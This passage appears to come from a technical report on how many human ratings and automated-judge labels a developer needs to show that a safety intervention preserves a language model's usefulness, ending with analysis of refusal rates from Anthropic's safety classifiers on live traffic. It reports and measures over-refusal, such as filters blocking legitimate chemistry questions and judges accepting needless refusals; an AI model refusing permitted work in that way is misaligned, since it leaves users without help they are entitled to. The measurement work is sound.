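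Each kappa threshold can be converted into a rater error rate, which affects how many items a developer needs to show preserved capability. If a model gives helpful answers 80% of the time, and raters' mistakes are independent and equally likely in both directions, a kappa of 0.8 means that each rater misjudges about 3.6% of answers, and a kappa of 0.667 means about 6.5%. With 10% discordance and a 2-point margin, the developer needs about 2,800 items at a kappa of 0.8 and 4,000 at 0.667, compared with 1,546 for perfect raters. A study sized for perfect raters would therefore have little more than half the items it needs, even if its raters met the stricter threshold.

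Raters can also agree and all be wrong, for example when they all believe a confident but incorrect explanation. Conversely, raters who often disagree about single answers can still produce a stable average. In *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (Steen and Markert, 2021), crowdworkers judged five summaries of each of 100 news articles, one from each of five sources. Agreement was low, with an alpha of 0.18 to 0.43 depending on the task and the type of scale. Steen and Markert then repeatedly split the ratings into two halves that shared neither raters nor articles, and compared the five sources' average scores. The average correlation between the halves was 0.91 to 0.98.

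These high correlations don't show that the study could detect a small loss. Average coherence scores ranged from 3.5 to 5.3 on a seven-point scale, and a spread that wide keeps a correlation high even when two neighbouring systems swap ranks. A developer comparing two similar versions needs the standard error of the difference, which neither alpha nor the correlation provides.

### More items or more ratings per item

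A common way to reduce rater error is to collect three ratings per answer and take the majority verdict. If each rater is wrong 10% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong when two or three of them are:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%.

The table applies this to the standard example, which has 10% discordance, a 2-point margin and 80% power. Total ratings count the ratings of both versions of the model.

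| Each rater's error rate | Items, one rating per answer | Total ratings | Items, majority of three | Total ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,359 | 6,700 | 1,775 | 10,600 |
| 10% | 5,893 | 11,800 | 2,490 | 14,900 |
| 20% | 15,285 | 30,600 | 6,138 | 36,800 |

Taking the majority of three ratings per answer requires fewer items but more ratings than rating each answer once. At a 10% error rate, the two plans cost the same if adding an item (writing the prompt and generating both answers) costs about 0.9 times as much as one rating. Single ratings on more items are cheaper if an item costs less than that, and three ratings per answer are cheaper if it costs more, as when experts have to write each prompt.

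When raters make many mistakes, a third plan needs fewer ratings than either of these. Two people rate each answer, and a third rates it only if they disagree. The verdicts are the same as with three ratings every time, but at a 10% error rate the first two raters disagree on only 18% of answers. The total falls from 14,900 ratings to about 10,900, which is also fewer than single ratings need. At a 5% error rate, single ratings need a total of 6,700, compared with 7,400 for this plan.

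The case for single ratings is much stronger when one human label scores both models. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) proves a theorem about finding the more accurate of two binary classifiers, programs that sort items into two classes. If the number of imperfect labels is fixed, it is best to label as many items as possible once each. In the standard example, a shared label that is wrong 10% of the time requires 2,416 items with one label each. Taking the majority of three labels per item reduces this to about 1,735 items but requires 5,200 labels. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that the theorem holds only when there are enough labels and under particular assumptions about the comparison.

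Developers can use this when they rate refusals. Whether a request was legitimate doesn't depend on which version answered it, so raters can label the request once, before they see any answer.

### Experiments on how to spend the ratings

Steen and Markert compared two ways of using the same number of judgements on their summaries. Studies with one judgement per summary had more power than studies in which several people judged the same summary, and their average scores were at least as close to those of the full study. Repeated judgements give a better score for a particular summary, but comparing two systems doesn't require that.

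Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, found the same for machine translation. Professional translators marked the errors in translations of 181 documents by 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese systems, with three raters for every document. The researchers drew many smaller simulated studies from these ratings and counted a pair of studies as stable if every significant difference in one had the same direction in the other. Studies that rated each document once were consistently more stable than studies that rated half as many documents twice.

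How the researchers assigned raters mattered even more. When the same rater judged all the systems' translations of a document, English–German rankings were about twice as stable as when translations were assigned without restriction. A strict rater lowers every system's score, so the strictness mostly cancels in the comparison. For a safety intervention, the same person should therefore rate both versions' answers to a prompt. If a rater misunderstands the prompt, for example, the mistake is then likely to affect both ratings, and shared errors require fewer extra items than independent ones.

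Riley and colleagues also tried correcting for strictness afterwards by subtracting each rater's average from that rater's scores and dividing by their standard deviation. This usually helped, most of all in studies that assigned raters poorly. The correction is risky for a developer if some raters see only the new version, because subtracting their average also subtracts any loss in capability.

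The study has limits that bear on safety work. Its raters were experienced professionals, and it measured whether studies agree with each other, so a bias shared by all the raters would count as stability. The best way to divide the work also differed between the two datasets, with equal shares for all raters working better for English–German and very unequal shares for English–Chinese. The English–Chinese raters agreed less on single documents (an average rank correlation of 0.29, against 0.40 for English–German) but more on the overall ranking (0.85 against 0.69). This is further evidence that agreement on single answers poorly predicts agreement on averages.

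### Why some simulations call for 25 raters

Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* They fitted a simulator to real ratings, such as how toxic people found social media comments. They then simulated one model whose responses had the same distribution as the human ones and another whose distribution differed slightly. With 1,000 items, they needed at least 25 raters per item for the difference to be significant on one metric, mean absolute error.

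On that metric, a model's error on an item is the distance between its average response and the average human response. An invented example shows why the metric needs many raters. Suppose people rate a comment from 0 to 100 with a standard deviation of 20. A perfect model's responses have the same distribution, while a worse model's are 5 points too high on average. With one human response and one response from each model, the average error is 22.6 points for the perfect model and 22.9 for the worse one. Both errors mostly reflect the spread of opinion among people. With 25 responses from people and 25 from each model, the average errors fall to 4.5 and 6.2 points, and the difference between the models is easy to see.

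A test of average helpfulness doesn't have this problem, because the developer only subtracts one version's average rating from the other's. Adding items reduces the effect of rater noise on that difference as much as adding raters does, and it also reduces the effect of variation between prompts. Homan and colleagues found that the best balance between items and raters depends on the metric. More items helped more than extra raters on a metric that counts the items on which each model comes closer to the human average.

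The underlying dispute is about what disagreement between raters means. Riley and colleagues compare systems by an average quality score, in which differences between raters are noise. Homan and colleagues assume that people legitimately differ and that the whole distribution of their opinions is the right answer. People can legitimately differ in this way on whether a refusal was warranted. If 60% of people think the model should answer a question about lock-picking, a majority vote gives the same verdict as if 95% did.

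*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026) extended the simulations to categorical ratings. For every dataset, at least one metric gave a reliable comparison with no more than 1,000 ratings in total, almost always with more than ten per item. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary of this work, Korn and Welty (2026) advise using more items to measure how often a model matches the majority vote, and more raters per item to capture the range of opinion.

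Their advice about the majority vote does not fit every dataset in the follow-up study. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest total number of ratings that gave a significant result. For accuracy against the majority vote, the best number of ratings per item was 1 on a set of social media comments. It was 40 on DICES, a set of 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people rated for safety, and 100 on a set of items that people in 21 countries rated for offensiveness. A developer should therefore try several combinations of item count and ratings per item on pilot data before adopting a rule from another task.

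None of these totals is suitable for a test with a 2-point margin. The follow-up study's main results come from randomly altering 30% of the worse model's responses, which changed its accuracy on the social media comments by about 6 points. The number of ratings needed usually grows with the inverse square of the difference, so a 2-point difference would need roughly ten times as many.

### The number of different people

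Three ratings per answer can come from three people who rate everything or from hundreds who each rate a few answers. This matters because each rater's judgements form a cluster, just as questions about one passage do. Steen and Markert surveyed 95 human evaluations of summaries and found that only 26 described in full who had rated what.

They used a model fitted to their own ratings to simulate studies of systems that were equally good on average. The simulated raters varied in strictness and in which system they preferred. Each study had 100 documents and three judgements per summary. An ordinary significance test should have given a false positive in 5% of the studies. The rate was about 40% when the same three people rated everything, and it was still about 3 percentage points too high with 60 people.

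A false positive rate of 40% means that the confidence interval should have been roughly 2.3 times as wide. In a non-inferiority test, an interval that is too narrow by this factor favours the developer, because an intervention whose true loss equals the margin would pass about 24% of the time instead of 5%.

Giving both versions to the same rater removes differences in strictness but not differences in taste. One rater may like the shorter answers of a safety-trained model while another finds them curt. Suppose these preferences make the measured loss vary between raters with a standard deviation of 3 points. With three raters, the average then has a standard error of at least 1.7 points, however many items they rate. For a 2-point margin and 80% power, the total standard error can be no more than 0.8 points, so the developer needs at least 14 raters even with unlimited items. With 30 raters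 who make no other errors, about 2,900 items are enough at 10% discordance.

Pandita and colleagues measured the effect of rater identity on real data. The social media comments came in batches of 20, with the same people rating a whole batch. When the researchers resampled each comment's ratings separately, 500 ratings were enough to show a significant difference in accuracy, but when they kept the batches together, it took 2,500. Since they tried only certain totals (250, 500, 1,000, 2,500 and so on), the true increase could be anywhere from about twofold to tenfold. On DICES, with 20% of the responses altered, 25,000 ratings were enough when the researchers ignored who had rated what, but even 50,000 weren't enough when they tracked the raters.

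An analyst can handle this with a mixed-effects model, which estimates how much raters and prompts vary. A simpler method is to divide the prompts into blocks, give each block to a different group of raters, and average the results within each block. Steen and Markert took the first two of these steps, with 20 blocks of five documents and three raters per block. The block averages are independent, so ordinary statistical tests work on them, but the study needs enough blocks and must be planned this way from the start.

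### How large human evaluations have been

*Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT* (Wei, Kocmi and Federmann, 2022) examines 4,004 comparisons between translation systems at Microsoft, each with about 600 ratings per system on a scale from 0 to 100. For each of the ten most tested language pairs, it estimates the smallest difference that the tests could reliably detect, which ranged from 1.0 to 4.4 points. In nine of the ten pairs, the typical difference between systems was smaller than the detectable difference, so most of the money was spent on comparisons that ended without a clear winner.

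The same ratings would be too few to support a strict claim of preserved quality. In a public translation contest that Wei and colleagues also analysed, crowdworkers' ratings had a standard deviation of about 29 points. With that spread, 600 separate ratings per system are enough for a non-inferiority margin of 4.2 points, but a 2-point margin needs about 2,700. Wei and colleagues conclude that statistical refinements save too few ratings and that a notable gain in power requires two to three times as many.

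They recommend interim testing, in which the evaluator plans a few early looks at the data and uses stricter significance thresholds to account for them. This would have saved 18% of the ratings with the same statistical power.

Safety researchers have also used human judgements of helpfulness. For *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic used a written list of principles and feedback from an AI model to train models to be harmless. Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations and chose the better of two models' answers. The researchers collected 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness across 24 model versions, and converted them into scores using the Elo rating system from chess.

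Measuring both qualities was a strength of the design, since it showed how much helpfulness each version lost in exchange for its harmlessness. But if the comparisons were spread evenly, each version was in only about 860 helpfulness comparisons, against various opponents. Even 860 direct comparisons between an old and a new version could only rule out a win rate below about 46% for the new one, with 80% power if the two are equally good. This calculation assumes that the comparisons are independent, so repeated judgements by the same workers would weaken the result.

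A win rate is also hard to translate into a loss of utility. Users may choose the old version 54% of the time because the new one fails on 8% of requests, or because they slightly prefer the old one's tone. A developer who wants to limit failures should also ask whether each answer was good enough to use.

### Mistakes that raters share

Majority voting reduces only independent mistakes. If nobody on the panel knows enough chemistry to spot a wrong answer, adding more raters with the same gap won't help. Suppose raters misjudge 10% of answers, and half of those errors are on answers that fool everyone. A majority of three then reduces the error rate to 5.8%, compared with 2.8% if all errors were independent. Adding more raters cannot bring it below 5%.

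Shared errors also raise agreement without making the raters more accurate. For the model that gives helpful answers 80% of the time, raters with a 10% error rate have a kappa of 0.53 if their mistakes are independent. If half of the mistakes are shared, kappa rises to 0.75. To find shared errors, the developer needs experts to judge a random sample of answers, including those the raters agreed on.

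Some disagreements are between social groups, and the choice of panel can then decide the result. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos studied ratings of toxicity and hate speech and found that raters' gender and race consistently explained part of the disagreement. They estimate that about 20 raters per comment are enough to attribute disagreement to such groups. If a safety intervention changes how a model discusses religion or race, a panel from one group could miss a loss that another group would notice.

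### Blinding, order, criteria and adjudication

The most damaging error raters share comes from their expectations about the new version. Raters who know which answers come from the safety-trained model may look harder for needless refusals, or may excuse them. The developer should hide which version wrote each answer and remove any formatting that reveals it. A typical refusal phrase may still give the version away, so it's worth asking raters at the end to guess which version wrote each answer. If they guess right much more than half the time, the blinding has failed.

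The order in which raters see the answers should also be randomised. If raters see the old version's answers first and become stricter as they tire, the new version will appear to have lost quality. In side-by-side comparisons, each version should appear first equally often, in case raters favour one position. Steen and Markert presented the summaries within each block in random order.

Written criteria reduce disagreements about what the scale means. Riley and colleagues found that translators could disagree on whether an error was minor or major, and they recommend clear guidelines and training. For refusals, the criteria should separate whether the model refused from whether it should have refused, because raters will agree much more easily on the first.

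The criteria given to raters can also change the result, so the plan written in advance should state them. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues told crowdworkers to prefer thoughtful harmless answers over evasive ones. The harmlessness scores for earlier types of model were closer together than in Anthropic's previous study, and the researchers suspect that this instruction was the reason.

In adjudication, an expert settles the doubtful cases. As with answer keys, the most useful items to recheck are those on which the versions seem to differ, including both gains and losses. In the example with a 10% error rate, ordinary raters would report a difference on 24.4% of items, and most of those differences would be rating errors. If an expert who makes no mistakes re-judges both answers on these items, the false differences disappear and 82% of the true ones remain. A 2-point loss then appears as 1.64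 points, and the developer needs about 1,890 items instead of 5,893. The expert has to check about 460 of the 1,890.

The expert needs to be blinded too. The developer should keep the original ratings, because they show how many verdicts the adjudication changed and in which direction.

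## Automated graders checked against human labels

Human ratings are slow and expensive, and a developer needs new ones every time the model changes. Most open-ended tests therefore now use a second language model, called a judge, to score the answers. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) attributes this shift to annotation costs and disagreement between annotators. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, collected 50,760 verdicts from judges for only about $12.

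At that price, the cost of ratings no longer limits the size of a test. A developer can grade 50,000 items instead of 1,500, which reduces the sampling error. But adding items doesn't reduce an automated judge's systematic mistakes, so the important number is now how many answers people must label to find out what the judge gets wrong.

### Testing a judge like a laboratory scale

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, tests whether an automated judge's scores show no difference when nothing has changed and reflect a loss of known size. The judge, Claude Sonnet 5, rated answers from 1 to 7. On 220 prompts, two samples from the same unmodified model differed by 0.05 points on average (95% interval −0.18 to 0.08). Comparing a compressed model with the average of the two samples gave an interval of about ±0.11 points, narrow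 enough to test the margin of 0.3 points that Kaplan had fixed in advance. A 4-bit version of the model passed, and a 3-bit version lost 0.70 points.

A month later, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) applied the method to changes in disposition rather than utility. The main test had 30 questions, each in six phrasings, about whether a model declines to seek more resources than its task needs. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model classified the replies. In the null test, 40 model configurations answered every question twice. The two sets of replies differed by 0.6 percentage points on average, and the 95% interval excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance.

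Kaplan trained copies of two small open models on 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of subtly harmful answers to produce changes of known strength. The table shows how many percentage points the share of well-behaved replies fell relative to a copy trained only on correct answers.

| Harmful share of training answers | Qwen, reasoning off | Qwen, reasoning on | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4.7 | 0.0 | not tested |
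| 50% | 15.0 | 0.9 | not tested |
| 75% | 30.4 | 1.2 | 18.6 |
| 100% | 42.9 | 12.1 | 30.6 |

The measured change grew with the harmful share. But when Qwen reasoned before answering, the change was undetectable up to a share of 75%, even though the weights were the same. A utility test that uses only one reasoning mode might similarly miss a loss in the other, but Kaplan did not test this.

Kaplan also split the noise in each comparison by source. The classifier's inconsistency, which he measured by having it score the same replies twice, accounted for 2% to 16% of the variance. The models' own randomness accounted for most of the rest. In the study of output quality, the judge accounted for 8% of the variance for one model and 12% for the other. He concludes that a developer who wants more precision should add questions instead of looking for a better judge.

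This conclusion applies only to random error. If a judge wrongly rejects the same answer every time, its verdicts are consistent, so the error adds nothing to the noise attributed to the judge.

### Whether the judge's errors cancel

Kaplan argues that a before-and-after comparison largely avoids this problem. If the judge's biases are the same for both versions, they cancel when the developer subtracts one score from the other, so the judge need not be more capable than the model. He makes an exception for changes that the judge cannot detect at all. As direct evidence, he cites the null test, which gives zero whatever errors the classifier makes.

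But the null test compares a model with itself, so both samples have the same tone, length and refusal habits. A judge that penalised every caveat would pass, because caveats would be equally common in both samples. The test therefore can't show that the judge's biases cancel between two versions that write differently.

Safety training often changes these features, so the judge's error rates can differ between the old and new versions, creating a false loss or hiding a real one. For example, if the new version refuses 4% of legitimate requests that the old one answered well, and the judge accepts half of these refusals as suitably cautious, a 4-point loss appears as 2 points.

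Kaplan's results show signs of such uneven errors. His classifier had trouble with replies based on a misunderstanding of the question, and these were more common in some versions than in others. When he excluded replies that took no position, a 5.0-point improvement in Qwen after training on correct advice shrank to 2.5 points and was no longer significant. On Llama, the effect of risky financial advice grew from 41 points to 47. Excluding replies also changes which questions count, so these shifts are only a rough measure of the classifier's error. A second judge, which rated replies from 1 to 7, recorded a slight decline for the same change in Qwen, so the choice of scorer can decide the apparent direction of a change when the true change is small.

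Grading errors don't fully cancel in a comparison, even when the grader's error rates are the same for both models. On 200 medical questions with known answers, the classifier labelled every correct answer safe but only 77% of the harmful answers harmful. It labelled 54% of the replies from the fully harmful Qwen copy harmful, so the true share was probably about 70%. The copy trained on correct advice gave almost no harmful answers for the classifier to miss. The classifier therefore understated the harmful share by about 16 points for the harmful copy and by close to zero for the other, which shrank the measured difference between them, as the attenuation formula predicts.

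Small human checks can't show whether the errors cancel. Kaplan reviewed 32 ratings in the study of output quality, four for each condition, and disputed none. By the auditors' zero-error rule, that result is compatible with an overall error rate of up to 9%. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, re-rated 226 answers, and its average disagreement with the main judge varied between conditions by up to 0.2 points in either direction. That is large compared with a margin of 0.3, though it could be chance with so few answers per condition.

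A developer might try to remove the effect of style statistically, for example by adjusting scores for length. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that this works only when length is unrelated to quality. In a set of human-rated summaries, longer summaries were better, and adjusting for length made it harder to pick out the best ones. Human raters should judge whether a longer, more cautious answer is better or just longer.

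### Uncertainty from the choice of judge

A different judge, or the same judge with differently worded instructions, might have given a different result. The usual standard error does not include this variation, only the variation between items. Messing estimates that the standard error was 43% too small in a test of safety classification and 57% too small on MMLU, where the extra variation came from prompts and models rather than judges. A standard error that is 50% too small makes the confidence interval half as wide as it should be.

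In the safety test, three judge models classified 141 answers as safe or unsafe, with five versions of the instructions. Disagreement between the judges about particular answers made up 44% of the total variance, while the wording of the instructions made up less than 5%. Most of this disagreement came from a few borderline cases where the judges disagreed about whether a refusal was adequate. The judges are therefore least reliable at grading refusals, which the developer most needs them to grade because safety training changes how a model refuses.

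More data can make the problem worse. Messing ran simulated tests on matches from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers. With 2,000 matches, the usual 95% confidence interval from one automated judge and one set of instructions contained the average over all judges and instructions only 78% of the time. With 100 matches, the interval was wider and contained that average much more often.

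Kaplan attributes little variance to the judge, while *CyclicJudge* (2026) attributes more than 94% of the variance in a benchmark score to differences between judges. The *CyclicJudge* figure includes differences in the judges' overall strictness, which cancel when the same judge, human or automated, grades both versions.

For the same reason, some of the variance Messing measured would cancel in a before-and-after test, so his percentages can't be used directly as a correction. A judge's tendency to favour one version over the other would not cancel, and he notes that his method does not capture interactions between the judge and the model it grades. Averaging several judges helps if their biases differ. In the safety test, three judges with three sets of instructions cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Averaging would not remove a bias that all the judges share, such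 as overrating polite refusals.

### Correcting the judge with human labels

Prediction-powered inference handles both biases that are shared across versions and biases that differ between them. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method, which combines a small set of real measurements with many machine-learning predictions and requires no assumptions about how good those predictions are. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) applies it to evaluating language models with automatic metrics.

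For a before-and-after comparison, the steps are:

1. The judge grades both versions' answers to every item. Subtracting the new score from the old gives the judge's loss on that item, *J*.
2. The developer draws a random subset of items, and people grade both answers without knowing which version wrote them. This gives the human loss, *D*.
3. On each item in the subset, the developer calculates the discrepancy, *D* − *J*.
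4. The developer adds the average discrepancy to the judge's average loss on the other items:

corrected loss = average *J* on the unlabelled items + average (*D* − *J*) on the labelled items.

Suppose the judge finds an average loss of 0.5 points on 20,000 unlabelled items. On 1,400 labelled items, people find a net loss of 28 items and the judge finds a net loss of 10. The judge understates the loss on the labelled items by 18/1,400, or 1.3 points, so the corrected loss is 1.8 points. The human labels alone would have given 28/1,400, or 2.0 points. The corrected estimate is lower because the judge found a larger loss on the labelled items (0.7 points) than on the unlabelled ones, which suggests that the labelled items happened to be slightly unfavourable to the new version.

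The result is unbiased whatever causes the judge's errors, because the labelled items are used to estimate the average error in the difference. This holds only if the labelled subset is random. If people label only short answers, for example, the correction will miss errors specific to long ones. The correction also treats the human grades as correct, so any errors the raters share remain.

If *N* is the number of unlabelled items and *n* the number of labelled ones, the standard error is

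√(variance of *J* / *N* + variance of (*D* − *J*) / *n*).

Grading more items with the judge shrinks only the first term. Suppose the discrepancy has a standard deviation of 0.3, and the judge grades so many items that the first term disappears. For a non-inferiority test with a 2-point margin, 80% power and no true loss, the number of human-labelled items is then

*n* = 6.18 × 0.3² / 0.02² ≈ 1,390.

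At 10% discordance, a test without the judge needs 1,546 human-labelled items, so even unlimited automated grading saves only about a tenth of the labelling. With only 10,000 unlabelled items, the developer would need about 1,890 human-labelled items, more than without the judge. Yet the judge is fairly accurate, since a standard deviation of 0.3 corresponds to misjudging about 4.7% of answers if its mistakes on the two versions are independent.

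Giving the judge less weight improves the method. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* does this by multiplying *J* by a factor λ in both averages. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, and with a well-chosen λ it is at least as precise as human labels alone. The next table applies this to the standard example of 10% discordance and a 2-point margin, assuming unlimited automated grading and independent errors.

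| Judge's error rate | Standard deviation of *D* − *J* | Human-labelled items, full weight | Human-labelled items, best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.14 | 310 | 260 |
| 2% | 0.20 | 610 | 460 |
| 4.7% | 0.30 | 1,390 | 800 |
| 10% | 0.43 | 2,840 | 1,140 |
| No judge | – | 1,546 | 1,546 |

A judge that is wrong 10% of the time nearly doubles the human work at full weight, but reduces it by a quarter at the best weight, about 0.33. The developer can estimate the standard deviation and the weight from a pilot, and *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides software for calculating the sample size.

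Choosing which items people label can further reduce the number of labels needed. In the row for 4.7%, the judge grades the two versions differently on about 17% of items. The developer can draw half of the labelled items at random from this group and half from the rest, estimate the loss separately for items where the judge finds a loss, a gain or no difference, and weight each estimate by that category's share of all items. This reduces the number of labelled items from 800 to about 460. Labelling only the items where the judge finds a difference would require even fewer labels, but it would miss every loss that the judge fails to detect.

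### The limit on what a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that no correction method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates.

For example, suppose a model answers 98% of requests correctly and the judge gives the right verdict on 98% of answers. Out of 10,000 answers, 200 are wrong. The judge flags 196 of them, but it also flags 196 of the 9,800 correct answers. Only half of the flagged answers are wrong, so people still have to do much of the labeling needed to find out how many failures there are. In experiments, Dorner and colleagues found savings even smaller than the theoretical limit.

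The theorem applies to the accuracy of a single model. In the paired example above, using the judge cuts the number of human labels needed by more than half only if it misjudges fewer than about 4.3% of answers. Some judges are this accurate, especially when they have a reference answer. For the newest models on their hardest tasks, a developer may have no judge that is clearly more accurate than the model.

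Kaplan therefore gives a different answer from Dorner and colleagues about whether a weaker judge is good enough. A weaker judge may be good enough if its errors are the same for both versions. If the developer can't assume this, they have to use human labels to determine the correction for the judge's errors, and using a weak judge then saves few labels.

### When human labels alone are better

A judge can also make a test less powerful. Feng and colleagues, whose correction for an imperfect grader appeared earlier, also work out when it beats a test that uses only the human labels. Let *t* be the share of failures that the judge flags, *f* the share of good answers that it flags, *L* the limit on the failure rate and *R* the true failure rate. In large samples, the judge helps only if

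(*t* − *f*)² > [*L*² × *t*(1 − *t*)/*R* + (1 − *L*)² × *f*(1 − *f*)/(1 − *R*)] / [*R*(1 − *R*)].

For example, the limit might be 25% and the true failure rate 15%. If the judge flags 90% of failures and 10% of good answers, the left side is 0.64 and the right side is 0.76, so the developer should ignore the judge and use only the human labels. If the judge instead flags 95% of failures and 5% of good answers, the left side is 0.81 and the right side is 0.40, so using the judge helps.

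A judge that is right 90% of the time can fail this test because the method uses the human labels only to measure the judge's errors. Prediction-powered inference also uses the labels to measure the failure rate, and it usually had more power in the experiments by Feng and colleagues. Those experiments covered toxic comments, hate speech and the safety of chatbot answers. But their method shows what kind of mistakes the judge makes. A developer who finds that the judge accepts a third of needless refusals can rewrite its instructions.

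*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) also finds that a corrected judge beats human labels alone only under some conditions, and that its advantage is greatest when the model succeeds about half the time. A utility test on which the model succeeds 95% of the time is much less favourable to the corrected judge.

Developers must finish revising the judge's instructions before the final test, and must use separate labels to do so. Feng and colleagues warn that using the same labels to choose a judge and then calibrate it raises the false positive rate. In Messing's simulation, trying ten configurations and reporting the best result raised the score by 0.26 points on a five-point scale with no change in quality. The advance plan should therefore also specify the judge, its version, its instructions and the number of items people will label.

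## Observation of deployed systems: refusals in real traffic and regressions that tests missed

A developer can also measure how much a safety intervention reduces a system's usefulness on the requests that users send. This traffic passes through the whole deployed system, including filters, routing and standing instructions that a benchmark run may leave out. Anthropic has published measurements of its safety filters on live traffic, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have described regressions that their own tests missed.

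### What a filter cost on 5,000 conversations

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe classifiers that Anthropic trained to block help with chemical weapons. One reads the user's request, and another reads the model's answer as the model writes it. The researchers tested them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 5,000 random conversations from the free and Pro tiers of Claude.ai. The refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations.

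The precision of this figure depends on how the researchers compared the two systems. A filter can only add refusals, so if they ran it over one fixed set of answers, all 19 changes went in the same direction, and the one-sided p value is about one in 500,000. If they generated new answers for the filtered system, some refusals would have appeared or disappeared by chance, and a net change of 19 could be noise.

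The table gives the interval under each reading. The second reading treats the two refusal rates as separate samples, so its interval depends on the baseline, which is the refusal rate without the filter. The table shows the interval for two baseline values.

| Reading | 95% interval for the rise (points) | Tightest margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Filter only adds refusals | 0.24 to 0.59 | 0.55 |
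| Both rates vary, baseline 1% | −0.05 to 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Both rates vary, baseline 2% | −0.19 to 0.95 | 0.86 |

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's post announcing the paper, describes the rise as not statistically significant. That fits the second reading, and the paper's error bars treat each rate as a separate sample. By that formula, the rise falls short of significance only if the unfiltered model refused more than about 0.8% of conversations.

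The first reading is more plausible because, in a smaller test in the appendix, Sharma and colleagues ran the filter on answers the model had already given and counted the additional blocks. If they did the same with the 5,000 conversations, the rise in refusals is real, and calling it non-significant understates the evidence for it. The rise is still small, since the data rule out an increase of 1 percentage point under every reading in the table. Under the first reading, a million similar conversations would contain between 2,400 and 5,900 additional refusals.

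The result applies to one filter at one setting. An earlier prototype, which the researchers had tuned to be as hard to evade as possible, refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. An improved version, whose rules differed from those of the chemical weapons filter, refused about 1.74%.

### Chemistry conversations

The smaller test in the appendix used 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real exchanges with ChatGPT. The model itself refused 3.6% of them, and the filter blocked another 3.4% (95% interval 2.4% to 4.7%), nearly doubling refusals. This additional block rate was about nine times the average over all traffic. The filter also blocked 26% of the graduate-level chemistry questions in GPQA.

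The 3.4% figure may be somewhat too low for other chemistry users, because the researchers also used WildChat to set the filter's thresholds. The 5,000 Claude.ai conversations don't have this problem, but they provide little evidence about chemistry. If 2% of them were about chemistry, the sample would contain 100 such conversations, and a block rate of 3.4% would produce three or four blocks.

Testing a separate margin for chemistry is easier with live traffic than with a benchmark because live traffic supplies many conversations, but someone still has to identify the ones about chemistry. Sharma and colleagues used a language model for this and kept only the conversations it rated as almost certainly about chemistry, which may have excluded borderline cases such as questions about cooking or cleaning products.

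### A month of shadow deployment

In a shadow deployment, a new filter reads live traffic and records what it would have blocked, while users still get answers from the existing system. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a shadow deployment of Anthropic's next filter from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The first stage reads the model's internal activations and takes little compute. It sent about 5.5% of traffic to a more accurate second classifier, which cleared nearly all of those exchanges. Overall, the filter flagged 0.05% of queries.

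The paper doesn't include the number of queries the filter processed, so readers can't calculate a confidence interval. In a sample of 5,000, a rate of 0.05% would produce only two or three flags. Measuring that rate to within 0.01 percentage points takes about 190,000 queries, which a month of traffic on a popular model should easily supply.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the post about this paper, compares the 0.05% with the earlier 0.38% and reports an 87% drop in refusals, but the two rates measure different things.

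| | 2025 figure | 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|
| Result | 0.38 points | 0.05% |
| Quantity | rise in refusals over the unfiltered model | share of traffic that the filter flags |
| Unit | conversations | queries |
| Traffic | Claude.ai, free and Pro | production traffic on Sonnet 4.5 |
| Model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Blocked topics | chemical weapons | chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |

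The unit could matter a great deal. If a conversation contains eight queries and the filter flags each independently with a probability of 0.05%, it flags about 0.4% of conversations, slightly more than the 2025 figure. Flags probably cluster in the same few conversations, which would make the true rate per conversation lower, and the researchers may have used the two words interchangeably. The published figures don't show how much the unit matters.

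The difference in what the two figures measure has the opposite effect. A flag rate overstates what the new filter adds because it includes requests that the model would have refused anyway, which the 2025 figure excludes.

Cunningham and colleagues also give a closer comparison, with refusal rates on production traffic of 0.073% for their version of the older design and 0.050% for the new one, a drop of 32%. Two intermediate designs had lower rates than either, 0.038% and 0.036%. These figures are still not fully comparable, because the systems protected different models. The appendix also says they all come from the first week after deployment, which doesn't match the month of shadow deployment described in the main text. The cleanest comparison would be to run both filters in shadow on the same traffic and count the queries that only one flags.

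### Why a flag is not yet an over-refusal

Anthropic's post calls the 0.05% a refusal rate "on harmless queries", but the paper reports only how many queries the filter flagged, with no human judgement of whether they were harmless. Some of those queries may have been real attempts to get help with weapons, which the filter should block. The same is true of the 19 conversations in the earlier sample.

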